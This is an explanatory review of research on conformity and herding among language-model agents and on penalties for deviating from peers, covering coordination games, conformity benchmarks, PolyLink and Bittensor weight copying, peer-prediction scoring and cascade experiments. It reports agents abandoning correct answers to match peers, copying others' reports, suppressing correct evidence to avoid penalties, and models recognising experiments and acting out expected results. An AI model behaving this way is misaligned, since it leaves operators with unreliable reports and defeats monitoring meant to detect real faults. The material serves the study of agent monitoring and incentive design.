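Both models and people matched more often when matching was rewarded and less often when differing was rewarded. But two copies of a model already agreed 58% of the time without any incentive, and rewarding matches added only 14 percentage points. People started with much more variety, agreeing only 14% of the time without an incentive. That is about what we would see if they chose evenly among seven answers, and rewarding matches cut the seven to about three. Copies of one model had little variety to lose, with equivalent numbers of 1.7 and 1.4.

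The comparison with free choice is slightly flawed because the coordination and divergence prompts told the models to think thoroughly before answering, and the picking prompt did not. Comparing the coordination and divergence prompts with each other avoids this problem, because they differ only in whether the same answer or a different one earns the reward. Agreement between copies of the same model was 27% when different answers were rewarded and 72% when matching answers were. Between different models, it rose from 9% to 53%. This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that a stated reward for agreement makes models' answers more alike.

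The effect of rewards varied widely between models. With a reward for matching, agreement between copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 61% to 85%, and with a reward for differing it fell to 12%. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92% or 93% of the time whatever the reward. Three of the 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, matched less often with a reward for matching than with no reward. Perhaps copies of these models gave their usual answer when there was no reward, but tried to work out the obvious answer when there was one and reached different conclusions.

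The reward also changed which answers the models chose. The share of answers that were 1 rose from 5.8% when any positive number would do to 78.8% when the models were rewarded for matching. The models had therefore switched to a number that a partner would be likely to pick, rather than repeating the one they gave most often without the reward.

### Why are copies bad at differing?

Models can fail to differ even when they understand that they should. For example, two copies that both avoid the obvious city can still choose the same obscure one. Ballestero and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning. The share that discussed choosing obscure answers was 68 percentage points higher when models were rewarded for differing, but agreement was only 31 points lower.

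Choosing at random would help participants earn the reward for differing. A participant that picks uniformly at random from *n* possible answers matches its partner with probability 1/*n*, whatever the partner does, which is about 8% for the 12 months of the year. Two copies of a fully deterministic model that read the same prompt always match, so they never earn the reward.

The models could produce more varied answers than they did when told only that differing would be rewarded. Ballestero and colleagues found that asking them to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random cut agreement between copies from 27% to 12%. Raising the temperature also appeared to reduce agreement, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Giving the copies different personas, modelled on the human participants, made them behave more like people, though differences remained. Using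 different models reduced agreement more, from 27% to 9%. An operator who wants varied behaviour may therefore do better to use a mix of models than to instruct copies of one model to differ.

In this game, a player must guess an answer it cannot see. An agent under statistical monitoring may be in the same position if it knows its peers are the baseline but doesn't see their work. The game has only two players, though, and missing a reward is a milder consequence than losing access to a database.

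### How often do models follow their peers with nothing at stake?

Even without a review or a reward, models often adopt other agents' wrong answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, an early test of this with 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone, then again after six other agents have answered. Its conformity rate is the share of its correct answers that become wrong the second time. When the six agents agreed on a wrong answer, the largest models from five families averaged a conformity rate of 23.5%. The average was 31.3% when the six had answered correctly in earlier rounds.

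The highest average that Weng and colleagues report, 47.2%, comes from the reverse arrangement, in which the six agents had been wrong earlier and then gave the correct answer. A model that ends up wrong there has moved away from its peers, so this figure measures distrust rather than conformity. The rates also varied widely between models. When their peers were wrong, Qwen2 7B gave up 95.3% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1 70B gave up 9.2%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

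In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Flash how it had supposedly answered a yes-or-no question, for example about green energy, and what share of its ten peers had answered the opposite. They varied that share and asked for the model's final answer each time. The model rarely switched when few peers disagreed, but the probability of switching rose steeply around a threshold, following an S-shaped curve.

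On average, more than 70% of its peers had to disagree before Gemini switched its answer half the time. On questions about green energy, this threshold ranged from 62% to 93%, depending on the original answer and on whether the question was about a value, belief, attitude, opinion or intention. ChatGPT-4o-mini's threshold was only about 40% to 50%, so it sometimes followed a minority.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert attached no consequences to the answers, but their curve suggests that a penalty would have the most effect on agents close to their threshold. A little extra pressure might make such an agent switch, while an agent far below its threshold would probably keep its answer. In a network, each switch also changes the count that other agents see, which could start a cascade.

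Conformity also depends on who the peers are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without group labels, the models gave up their own judgement for the peers' answer in 13.3% of cases. The rate was 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Those figures average over three ways of forming groups: AI systems and humans, different model families, and an arbitrary division into blue and green.

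The arbitrary division by colour is the most revealing, because colour carries no information about who is right. The models still followed their own colour in 16.4% of cases and the other colour in only 4.2%. The agents an operator compares will often be copies of one model, so the rates for a model's own group are probably the relevant ones.

A lone peer with the correct answer helped little. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and the correct peer to the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. An honest, correct outlier may therefore fail to persuade the others, and could even make them more likely to follow the majority. Step-by-step reasoning helped more. It cut the conformity rate without group labels from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most group effects became too small to distinguish from chance.

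Soffer and colleagues also cite investigators' reports on a recent breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents called themselves "the swarm" and faced strong pressure to conform to the group's emerging norms. The reports have no comparison group, so they cannot show what caused the pressure, but unlike the experiments, they describe agents working together over time.

### How much of this is social pressure?

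When peers repeat a wrong answer, the prompt gains both a speaker and text that asserts the answer, and most conformity tests don't separate the two. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, did so by removing the speaker. Six small open models answered a question, read a few inserted lines and answered again. In the main test, six lines asserted whichever wrong answer the model had rated most likely.

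| Inserted text | Correct answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer from named people in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity therefore remained when there was no one to conform to. Bare labels such as "Person 1" lowered the rate, and only the expert panel clearly raised it. Rewording the six lines so they didn't repeat one another made almost no difference. When the lines named an option that did not exist, the rate dropped to 15.2%. Hu and Qu conclude that most of the effect is informational, meaning that models treat the asserted answer as evidence. In a smaller test, the effect roughly halved when a short clause introduced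 the same lines as an unrelated random string.

This undermines the background rates as measures of social pressure. BenchForm has a condition without peers, but none that shows the peers' answers without attributing them to anyone. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's percentages of disagreeing peers may also influence agents as evidence rather than as social pressure. The figures still show how easily agents adopt wrong answers from each other, which matters to an operator whatever the reason, but not how much of this a penalty would cause.

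Comparisons that hold the asserted answer fixed are safer. Soffer and colleagues changed only the labels on the peers, so the difference they found between groups cannot come from the repeated answer alone. Bito and colleagues kept the opinions of the agent's colleagues the same and changed the sentence about the ballot or the review. In Ballestero and colleagues' games, no peer asserted an answer. Hu and Qu attached no reward or penalty to any answer, so their results don't show what a penalty would add.

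*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises a different objection, that many models can recognize when they are in an experiment. It audits 576 simulations of human groups against six requirements, one of which is that the agents should be unaware of what the experimenter is testing. Six recent models correctly identified the purpose of these simulations from their instructions in 65.2% of cases. Among the 34 studies of conformity and peer influence, only 15.6% of those that could be rated met the unawareness requirement. A model trained on descriptions of the classic conformity experiments might act out the expected result.

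The audit also repeats a herding experiment that Cho and colleagues published in 2025. In the original, a single model read how many others had chosen each answer. In the new version, agents held a round-table discussion, and the model had to work out the others' opinions from what they wrote. Herding became significantly weaker, and in some configurations it disappeared. The average reduction was moderate. The odds that a model changed its answer differed by a factor of 1.54 between the two versions, which would lower a rate of 50% in the original, for example, to 39%.

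It is also unclear what caused the reduction. The discussion hid the purpose of the experiment but made the majority harder to see. A model that can't keep track of the others' views may conform less even if its tendency to conform is unchanged. Agents in real systems may see either kind of information, since some read each other's messages while others receive a tally of votes.

The audit challenges the claim that language models behave like people. That claim matters less here, because an operator wants to know what agents do when they expect a penalty, whether or not people would do the same. Ballestero and colleagues were testing awareness of the incentive as part of their study, so the audit's objection has little force against their result. It has more force against Bito and colleagues, because a prompt that lists unanimous colleagues and then mentions a performance review makes the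 expected behaviour easy to guess. A model might give the expected answer in a test about fruit but act differently when a real task depends on its choice.

I would put most weight on the finding that models give more similar answers when they are rewarded for matching. It is plausible that judgement alone also increases conformity, since Bito and colleagues saw this in most of the models they tested, but this needs to be tested with more than one question and a design whose purpose is less obvious.

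In both experiments, an AI model loses nothing by voting for the other fruit or naming a different city, whereas an honest outlier that conforms gives up a method that suits its task. In terms of the quadratic model, the experiments include the pull towards the group but omit the loss from doing the task less well. Their results may therefore overstate how far a penalty would move an agent that has a good reason to be different.

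### An experiment with a real penalty

None of these seven works describes a test that penalises agents for being statistical outliers and then measures how varied the group remains. Some experiments do study punishment, for example in public goods games, but there players are usually punished for not contributing, which harms the group whether or not it is unusual.

A direct test could use groups of 20 agents with planning tasks that a program can score. For 16 of them the common method would work best, and for the other 4 an unusual but permitted method would. The experimenter would then know in advance which agents are honest outliers and how much each loses by conforming. Every agent would see the same summary of what its peers did in the previous round, so that only the consequences differed between groups:

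| Group | What happens after each round |
|---|---|
| No monitoring | Nothing |
| Score only | Agents learn their anomaly scores |
| Outlier penalty | Agents above a threshold lose part of their computing budget for the next round |
| Random penalty | The same number of agents lose the same amount, chosen by lot |
| Rule-based penalty | Agents lose the same amount only if a check shows that they broke a rule |

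The most important comparison is between the outlier penalty and the random penalty. Agents in both groups are penalised equally often, but imitating others protects them only under the outlier penalty. If the outlier penalty makes methods more alike than the random one does, the agents are responding to the link between being different and being punished. The score-only group would show whether being judged is enough to make agents conform without a material loss, as the performance-review result suggests.

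The main outcomes would be how often the agents' methods agree and how well the four honest outliers score on the task. Penalised agents would have to stay in the group, because removing them would make it more uniform even if no agent had changed its method. Agents in one group influence each other, so each group counts as a single observation, and 30 groups of 20 agents would provide 30 observations, not 600.

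Further groups could test the theory of uncertain limits. The experimenter would tell half of them the exact threshold and the other half only that one exists. If Calfee and Craswell's reasoning applies to AI agents, the groups that don't know the threshold should use a narrower range of methods. The experimenter could also announce after some rounds that the penalties have ended. Agents that conformed only to avoid a loss should then return to their own methods, while agents that came to believe in the common method should keep it.

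Two checks would answer the methodological objections. Some groups would read about the common method in a note that doesn't mention peers, which would show how much of the change depends on the information coming from peers. Separate copies of each model would read the instructions and guess the experiment's purpose, so the experimenter could reword any instructions that gave it away. The models should come from several families, because a test on Gemma 3 27B alone might find no response to any incentive, and a test on GPT-5.1 alone might find a response only when the consequences are explicit.

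## What happens when agents are fined for disagreeing with their peers?

Some systems already fine agents that disagree with their peers, but they lack the comparison groups needed to measure conformity. *PolyLink* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where people, called workers, rent out spare computers to run language models. Because workers might secretly swap in a cheaper model, a committee of validators scores the quality of the answers, and the score determines each worker's pay.

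Each validator puts down a deposit in tokens. After each round, a program on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) collects the scores *s*ᵢ and takes their median *m*. It fines every validator for which

|*s*ᵢ − *m*| > *T*

where *T* is a fixed threshold. The fine is a share γ of the deposit, so after *k* fines a validator has (1 − γ)ᵏ of its deposit left. Nobody has to show that the score was wrong. This is an anomaly-based sanction in its plainest form.

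Suppose a worker has swapped in a poor model that deserves a score of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Validators A to D run a quick check that misses the problem, but E examines the answers carefully. The threshold of 0.20 and the fine of 10% are illustrative.

| Validator | Score | Distance from the median of 0.78 | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.03 | None |
| B | 0.78 | 0 | None |
| C | 0.80 | 0.02 | None |
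| D | 0.82 | 0.04 | None |
| E | 0.30 | 0.48 | 10% of deposit |

E is the only accurate validator and the only one that pays. Seven rounds like this would cost it more than half its deposit.

A shared blind spot of this kind is plausible. In tests by Liu, Cao and colleagues, a small program that measures how well an answer fits its question caught 33 of 50 false answers. A large language model acting as judge caught 49, but it also rejected 6 of 50 good answers. PolyLink's validators are supposed to combine the two methods, so A to D are not doing the full check.

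PolyLink's security argument depends on fewer than a third of validators being malicious and on the honest scores keeping the median close to the truth. But honest validators can make the same mistakes. If five judges each reject 12% of good answers, as the language model did, and their errors are independent, a majority will reject about 1.4% of good answers. If all five use the same judge model and make the same errors, the majority will reject 12%. A sixth validator with a better judge would then risk a fine whenever it was right and the others were wrong.

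The rule also gives validators little reason to look at the answers. They share their part of the payment in proportion to their deposits, however accurate their scores are, so a validator's safest report is its best guess at the median. As a group, they gain from low scores, because they receive whatever the worker loses. With the settings Liu, Cao and colleagues used, validators receive 30% of the payment when a model scores 1 and all of it when the model scores 0, and nobody would be fined if they all reported 0. The published tests cover speed, detection accuracy and the division of rewards, but not the fines.

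### Why an agent might hide correct evidence

Economists have studied how to pay for honest reports that nobody can check against the truth. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) first showed what goes wrong when raters are paid just to agree, then proposed a method called peer prediction.

In one example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product gives 85% of raters a good experience, and a low-quality one gives 45% a good experience. A rater who has a bad experience should believe there is a 79% chance that the product is low-quality. But even low-quality products satisfy many people, so there is still a 54% chance that the next rater will have a good experience. A rater who earns a point for matching the next report therefore does better to say "good" despite having had a bad experience.

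Peer prediction pays raters according to how well their reports predict another rater's report. The organiser knows the probabilities above, so it can calculate that a report of "good" implies a 71% chance that another rater will say "good", while a report of "bad" implies a 54% chance. It then pays the natural logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the other rater's actual report. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, but the organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive.

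| Rater's experience | Point for matching: says "good" | Point for matching: says "bad" | Peer prediction: says "good" | Peer prediction: says "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.71 | 0.29 | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Bad | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.75 | −0.69 |

The table shows a rater's expected payment if the other rater is honest. If raters earn a point for matching, a rater does best by saying "good" whatever happened. Under peer prediction, a rater does best by reporting honestly in both rows. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

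Raters can also settle into an equilibrium where everyone says "good" without trying the product. A rater who says "good" like the rest receives −0.34 every time, and one who says "bad" receives −0.62, so nobody gains by switching. When everyone reports honestly, raters average −0.63, so they do better by all saying "good", and they avoid the trouble of trying the product. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves a similar result for several later schemes: when nobody checks reports against the truth, every agent can earn more in an equilibrium based on a shared, low-quality signal than by reporting a better but noisier one.

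People find these equilibria in practice. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues with online workers. The workers could see how much each combination of reports would pay, and they soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that the workers were honest more often when their pay was fixed. The game was very simple and the players were human, so the experiment shows only that the problem can occur outside theory.

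Uniform answers can also emerge without coordination. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) studied raters whose evidence varies by degree, such as a sense of how good an essay is, but who can report only "high" or "low". Suppose the average essay is worth 0, the organiser asks for "high" above 0.1, and raters earn a point for agreeing with a peer. A rater whose impression is 0.11 is supposed to say "high", but there is only about a 48% chance that a peer's impression is also above 0.1, so the rater does better to say "low".

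If raters close to the cut-off switch, the effective cut-off rises, perhaps to 0.13. Raters just above the new cut-off then have the same reason to switch, and in this model the process continues until everyone says "low". A cut-off below 0 moves the other way until everyone says "high". Only a cut-off of exactly 0 stays where it is, and any small disturbance starts it moving.

### What happened in Bittensor

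Bittensor is much larger than PolyLink and has real money at stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) puts the market value of its token, TAO, at about $2.1 billion. The network is divided into separate markets called subnets. In each one, miners do a task such as answering prompts, and validators grade them by giving each miner a weight. In the system Lui and Sun studied, 41% of a subnet's new tokens went to its miners, 41% to its validators, and 18% to its creator.

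Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains the rule that turns weights into pay. Each miner's benchmark is the highest weight that validators holding at least half of the stake (the tokens backing them) give or exceed. Any weight above the benchmark is cut down to it. Suppose validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The second and third hold 60% of the stake and both give at least 0.3, so the benchmark is 0.3 and the third validator's 0.6 counts as 0.3.

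A validator earns through "bonds", which are claims on the rewards of the miners it has backed. Excess weight adds less to a bond, or nothing under the strictest setting. A validator that gives a successful miner too little weight also earns less, because it gets a smaller share of that miner's rewards. Unlike PolyLink's fine, this penalty reduces future earnings, not the deposit. Because the benchmark is weighted by stake, matching it can mean agreeing with very few peers. In the median subnet that Lui and Sun examined, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake.

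Because the weights were public, validators could copy them. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the network's developers, reports that some validators that did no grading earned at least as much as those that did. It also shows that, if the miners' rewards stay fixed, a validator maximises its pay for a single round by reporting the consensus.

According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, large copiers waited for the weights to appear, calculated the stake-weighted median and submitted it as their own. The median predicts the consensus better than any one validator's honest judgement, so these copiers earned more per token than honest validators. High returns also attract tokens from other holders. Taostats' *Weight Copying* adds that miners on some subnets ignore validators with little stake, so a new validator might copy just to build up enough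 stake to do the job properly.

Copying can also stop the consensus from responding to new evidence. If copiers repeat the last published consensus and hold more than half of the stake, the consensus cannot change, whatever honest validators report. If copiers hold 40%, honest validators can change it only if more than about five-sixths of them, by stake, agree. These thresholds follow from the rule, but the documents on copying don't report how much stake copiers held.

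Independent data provide only limited evidence about copying. Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, a company with its own decentralised AI platform, analysed 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025. Among validators, agreement with the consensus correlated with reward at about 0.5, but stake correlated with reward at 0.80 to 0.95 and with agreement at 0.45 to 0.65. At the midpoints of those ranges, the correlation between agreement and reward would be almost zero after allowing for stake, though at the ends it could be clearly positive or negative. The data therefore don't establish that agreement itself raised pay, and Lui and Sun did not measure copying directly.

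### What hiding the weights fixed

Bittensor's main response was to hide submissions. Under a system called Commit Reveal, validators submit encrypted weights, which become public only after a set delay. Until then, a copier can see only old weights. If the miners' performance has changed in the meantime, the old weights will be far from the new consensus and the copier will earn less.

Opentensor tested the idea by simulation before relying on it. It added an imaginary validator with 5% of the stake to historical data from 30 subnets and had it always report the latest consensus it could see. The outcome was *G*, the copier's pay per token divided by the median validator's:

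| Value of *G* | What it means for the copier |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Copying pays better than typical validating |
| Between 0.82 and 1 | Copying pays less, but still more than handing its tokens to an honest validator |
| 0.82 or below | Handing over its tokens pays at least as well |

The second limit is 0.82 because validators keep 18% of what they earn on other people's tokens. In 20 of the 30 subnets, *G* fell below 1 with delays of 1.2 to 22.8 hours. In the other ten, no delay up to about a day was enough. *G* did not fall as low as 0.82 in any subnet, so Opentensor expected copiers to stay. *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor* (Liu, Yu and Steeves, 2024) used the same historical period and found that longer hiding periods reduced the copier's relative pay by 0% to 11%, depending on the subnet.

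The simulation probably makes copying look less attractive than it was. Some validators in the historical data may already have been copiers, which would raise the median that the simulated copier had to beat. The other validators also could not change their behaviour in response to the delay, so the results are only a rough guide to what happened afterwards.

Hiding weights also delays recognition of new miners, which may lose their places before validators' good scores take effect. It does little where rankings rarely change, because old weights are still accurate. Bittensor's guide acknowledges this limitation and advises subnet owners to choose tasks on which miners keep improving.

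There is weak evidence that the problem has since shrunk. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a staking company as saying that the difference in returns between copiers and other validators is now negligible. The company credits both its own system and Bittensor's defences, and it has an interest in reassuring customers.

Validators would still be rewarded for agreeing even if their weights were perfectly secret. A validator that cannot see the others' weights still does best by predicting them, and one that has found an excellent but unknown miner still expects to be in the minority. In 2025, Bittensor acknowledged that earlier versions of its rule had under-rewarded validators that recognised good miners early. Under the second version, a validator could not build a bond with a miner until validators with at least half of the stake were also voting for it.

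The third version, Yuma 3, lets a validator's bond to a miner start growing before other validators back that miner. Another setting, Liquid Alpha, adjusts how fast each bond grows, so that a validator can gain more by backing a miner before the consensus does. Subnet owners decide whether to turn on either feature. Both help an honest outlier whose peers eventually agree with it. If they never agree, the miner earns little and so does the validator that backed it, even if the validator was right.

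### Was copying a way to save effort or to avoid a penalty?

Grading costs money, and a validator might copy to avoid doing it. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) describes a related problem called the Verifier's Dilemma. If checks are so effective that nobody cheats, checking finds nothing but still costs money. A verifier can then save money by always reporting that all is well, but once every verifier does this, cheating becomes safe again. Agents can therefore reach the same answer because they are saving money, without any wish to fit in.

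Opentensor's working paper distinguishes "lazy" copiers, which don't evaluate the miners at all, from "active" copiers, which evaluate them and then submit someone else's weights anyway. This distinction would help to separate the motives for copying. Only an active copier has evidence to suppress, so it is the one that would show normative conformity. It has already done the evaluation, so it can't be copying to save that work.

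Opentensor reports observing lazy copying. The higher pay for matching the consensus would also encourage validators to discard their own findings, but the reports don't show that any did so to avoid a loss. Lazy copiers may also care about the penalty, since submitting random weights would save them just as much effort but pay less. So Bittensor is good evidence that a reward for agreement determines what free-riders report, but weaker evidence that it stops validators that have done the work from reporting what they found.

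These validators are also programs that people run for profit. In most cases the operator probably decided to copy, so the copying is weak evidence of what a language-model agent would do if it learned of the rule by itself.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the motives. Researchers would give every validator a finished, accurate evaluation, hide the other validators' reports, and vary only the penalty for departing from the consensus. Saving effort could not then explain any shift towards the expected majority. Bittensor's penalty is adjustable, so comparing its subnets might provide a natural version of this test, though owners who choose different penalties probably also run different kinds of markets.

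### Can better scoring rules remove the pressure?

Several scoring rules still pay agents by comparing their reports but avoid rewarding the most common answer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each respondent for two things: an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, even if few people give it. The main part of the score is

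ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the five validators can report only "sound" or "degraded". A to D say "sound", and each expects 5% of reports to say "degraded". E says "degraded" but predicts 20%, because it knows that the quick check misses this fault. The geometric average of the predictions is 6.6%, and the actual share is 20%. E, which PolyLink would have fined, now does best, scoring about +1.1 on the main part compared with about −0.1 for each of the others.

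In a later paper, Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same idea to choose an answer rather than to pay respondents. Their method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. People who know an unfamiliar fact often also know that most others will get it wrong, whereas people who are mistaken tend to expect agreement. In the example, the arithmetic average of the predictions for "degraded" is 8% and its actual share is 20%, so the method selects "degraded", which is correct.

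But five validators are far too few to rely on. If E had reported "degraded" only because its software malfunctioned, that answer would still be one report in five and look surprisingly popular. Prelec's proof applies to a very large group whose members start from the same beliefs, treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, and expect the others to answer honestly. Copies of one AI model may well start from the same beliefs, but they may also share the same mistakes.

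Another fix compares reports across many tasks. An agent earns a point if its report matches a peer's on the same task, and loses a point if it matches the peer's report on a different task. Agents that always say "good" match in both comparisons, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that under a rule of this type, the expected payoff is zero when both agents' reports are uninformative.

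The method also removes the incentive to hide a less common experience. In the example from Miller and colleagues, 65% of experiences are good and 35% are bad. After a bad experience, an honest report of "bad" matches the peer's report 46% of the time on the same product and 35% on a different one, for an expected gain of 0.11. Saying "good" matches 54% of the time on the same product and 65% on a different one, for an expected loss of 0.11.

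This calculation assumes that the tasks are similar, that their outcomes are independent and that the peer reports honestly. Frongillo and colleagues found a further limit when agents have graded evidence. Often only one useful cut-off between "high" and "low" can persist, and the organiser can't choose it, so an organiser that wants a strict standard may get a lenient one. Uninformative equilibria do become unstable under certain conditions, which is an improvement on paying for agreement.

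They also mention that agents can all base their reports on something irrelevant, such as the first word of an essay, which is a known weakness in these methods. These reports would vary from task to task and match each other, so the agents would earn well without assessing quality. PolyLink's quick check raises a milder version of this problem. If A to D always used it, their reports on the same answer would match more often than their reports on different answers, and the multi-task rule would reward them for it. E would agree with them less often when it caught something they had missed.

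The organiser needs information from outside the group to correct a mistake that most agents share. Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with planted test cases. A verifier that always reports success misses the planted cases, so it cannot expect to profit. They also criticise schemes that treat the majority's answer as the truth, especially where verification involves chance or one outcome is very rare. Their guarantees assume that the other verifiers are honest and that the organiser knows how reliably a careful check detects each kind of case.

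Opentensor suggests a simpler version without peer comparison, in which validators occasionally grade work whose quality the organiser already knows. If a test appears with probability *p*, a penalty of around 1/*p* keeps dishonesty unprofitable on average, so rarer tests need larger penalties. In the five-validator example, A to D would fail a test that contained the fault they had missed, and E would pass. But the organiser could only plant that kind of fault if they already knew about it.

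## Can imitation carry a whole population to the wrong answer?

A fine for disagreement does the most harm when the majority is mistaken. In the PolyLink example, four validators were wrong because they all ran the same quick check. A majority can also be wrong because its members copy each other, even if most of them have evidence for the right answer. Two papers from 1992 showed that this can happen even among rational people: Banerjee's *A simple model of herd behavior*, and *A theory of fads, fashion, custom, and cultural change as informational cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

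In herding, agents copy earlier choices, which gives early choices more weight than they merit. In an information cascade, the earlier choices outweigh any evidence a new agent has, so it copies them regardless. Suppose agents decide in turn which of two software fixes works, A or B, and both are equally likely at the start. Each agent runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier agents' choices but not their test results. A works, but the first two tests happen to favour B.

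| Agent | Its own test favours | Earlier choices | Chance that B works, given what the agent knows | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | None | 70% | B |
| 2 | B | B | 84% | B |
| 3 | A | B, B | 70% | B |
| 4 | A | B, B, B | 70% | B |
| 5 | A | B, B, B, B | 70% | B |

The third agent can work out that the first two tests favoured B. Its own test cancels one of them, so B is still the better bet. The fourth agent knows that the third would have chosen B whatever its test showed, so it learns nothing from that choice. The fourth and every later agent are therefore in the same position as the third, and a thousand agents could choose B because of two unlucky tests.

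The first two tests are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two agents start afresh. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. An agent that relied only on its own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps each agent. But if 100 agents ran their tests separately and then voted, they would almost never choose the wrong fix.

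An honest outlier with better evidence can break a wrong cascade. If the tenth agent runs a more thorough test that is right 90% of the time, and the result favours A, the chance that A works rises to 62% and the agent chooses A. Later agents that know how thorough the test was will go back to relying on their own results.

*Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites Weizsäcker's 2010 review of cascade experiments, which found that participants follow their own information instead of the crowd more often than is best for them individually. This presumably helps people who choose later, because it reveals evidence that copying would have hidden.

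### An experiment with 168,480 agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents herd in the same way. It adapted Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. In Music Lab, people could download songs by unknown bands from parallel online markets, or "worlds", which all offered the same 48 songs. Eight worlds showed how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and one did not. The songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict in the worlds that showed the counts.

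The new version used 13 language models and 48 songs from Suno, a music generator. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics without hearing the music, and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What the agents saw |
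|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, no counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles ranked by count, with counts |

*The PIMMUR Principles* objects that herding tests often give a single agent made-up figures about its peers. Here the counts came from the agents' own earlier choices, so a small early lead for one option could grow.

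Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world's recommendations departed from the independent world's. If song *i* gets a share *p*ᵢ of the recommendations in one world and *q*ᵢ in the independent world, the divergence is

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the shares are identical. If all 48 songs were equally popular in the independent world, but only *k* of them split the recommendations equally once counts were visible, the divergence would be ln(48/*k*). The models' average under strong influence was 1.19, which corresponds to about 15 songs splitting the recommendations.

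On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people under weak influence and about four times as far under strong influence. The gap narrowed because ranking the list by popularity affected people much more than it affected the models. People also prefer songs near the top of a randomly ordered list, while most of the models did not, so people may have been responding partly to a song's position in the ranked list rather than to its popularity.

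Five of the 13 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people. Models with higher scores on a general capability index also diverged less. The effects of reasoning and general capability are hard to separate, because the three highest-scoring models were all reasoning models.

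### Did the first few agents decide the outcome?

Hashemi and colleagues found that different songs won in different worlds, so visible counts did more than exaggerate the agents' shared tastes. Under strong influence, two worlds differed between eight and nine times as much as two random halves of the independent population did. The worlds had the same model, songs and instructions, and their personas came from the same procedure, so the differences grew out of chance events early on.

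They also compared two predictors of a song's popularity. One was its share in the independent world, which they call its intrinsic appeal. The other was its share among the first 30 agents in the same world, which they used to predict the choices of the later agents. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Population | Weak: appeal | Weak: first 30 | Strong: appeal | Strong: first 30 |
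|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B, 690 agents in each strong-influence world reproduced the first 30 agents' ranking almost exactly, and that ranking had little to do with the model's preferences when no counts were shown. But among people under weak influence, appeal predicted later choices much better than the first 30 participants did.

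People also recovered from bad starts. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices (downloads for people, recommendations for models) into an earlier and a later half and checked which half agreed better with intrinsic appeal. The later half agreed better in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among the models, agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. Reasoning models stayed closer to their independent choices than the other models did, but they didn't reliably correct themselves either. The models might still recover in a longer run.

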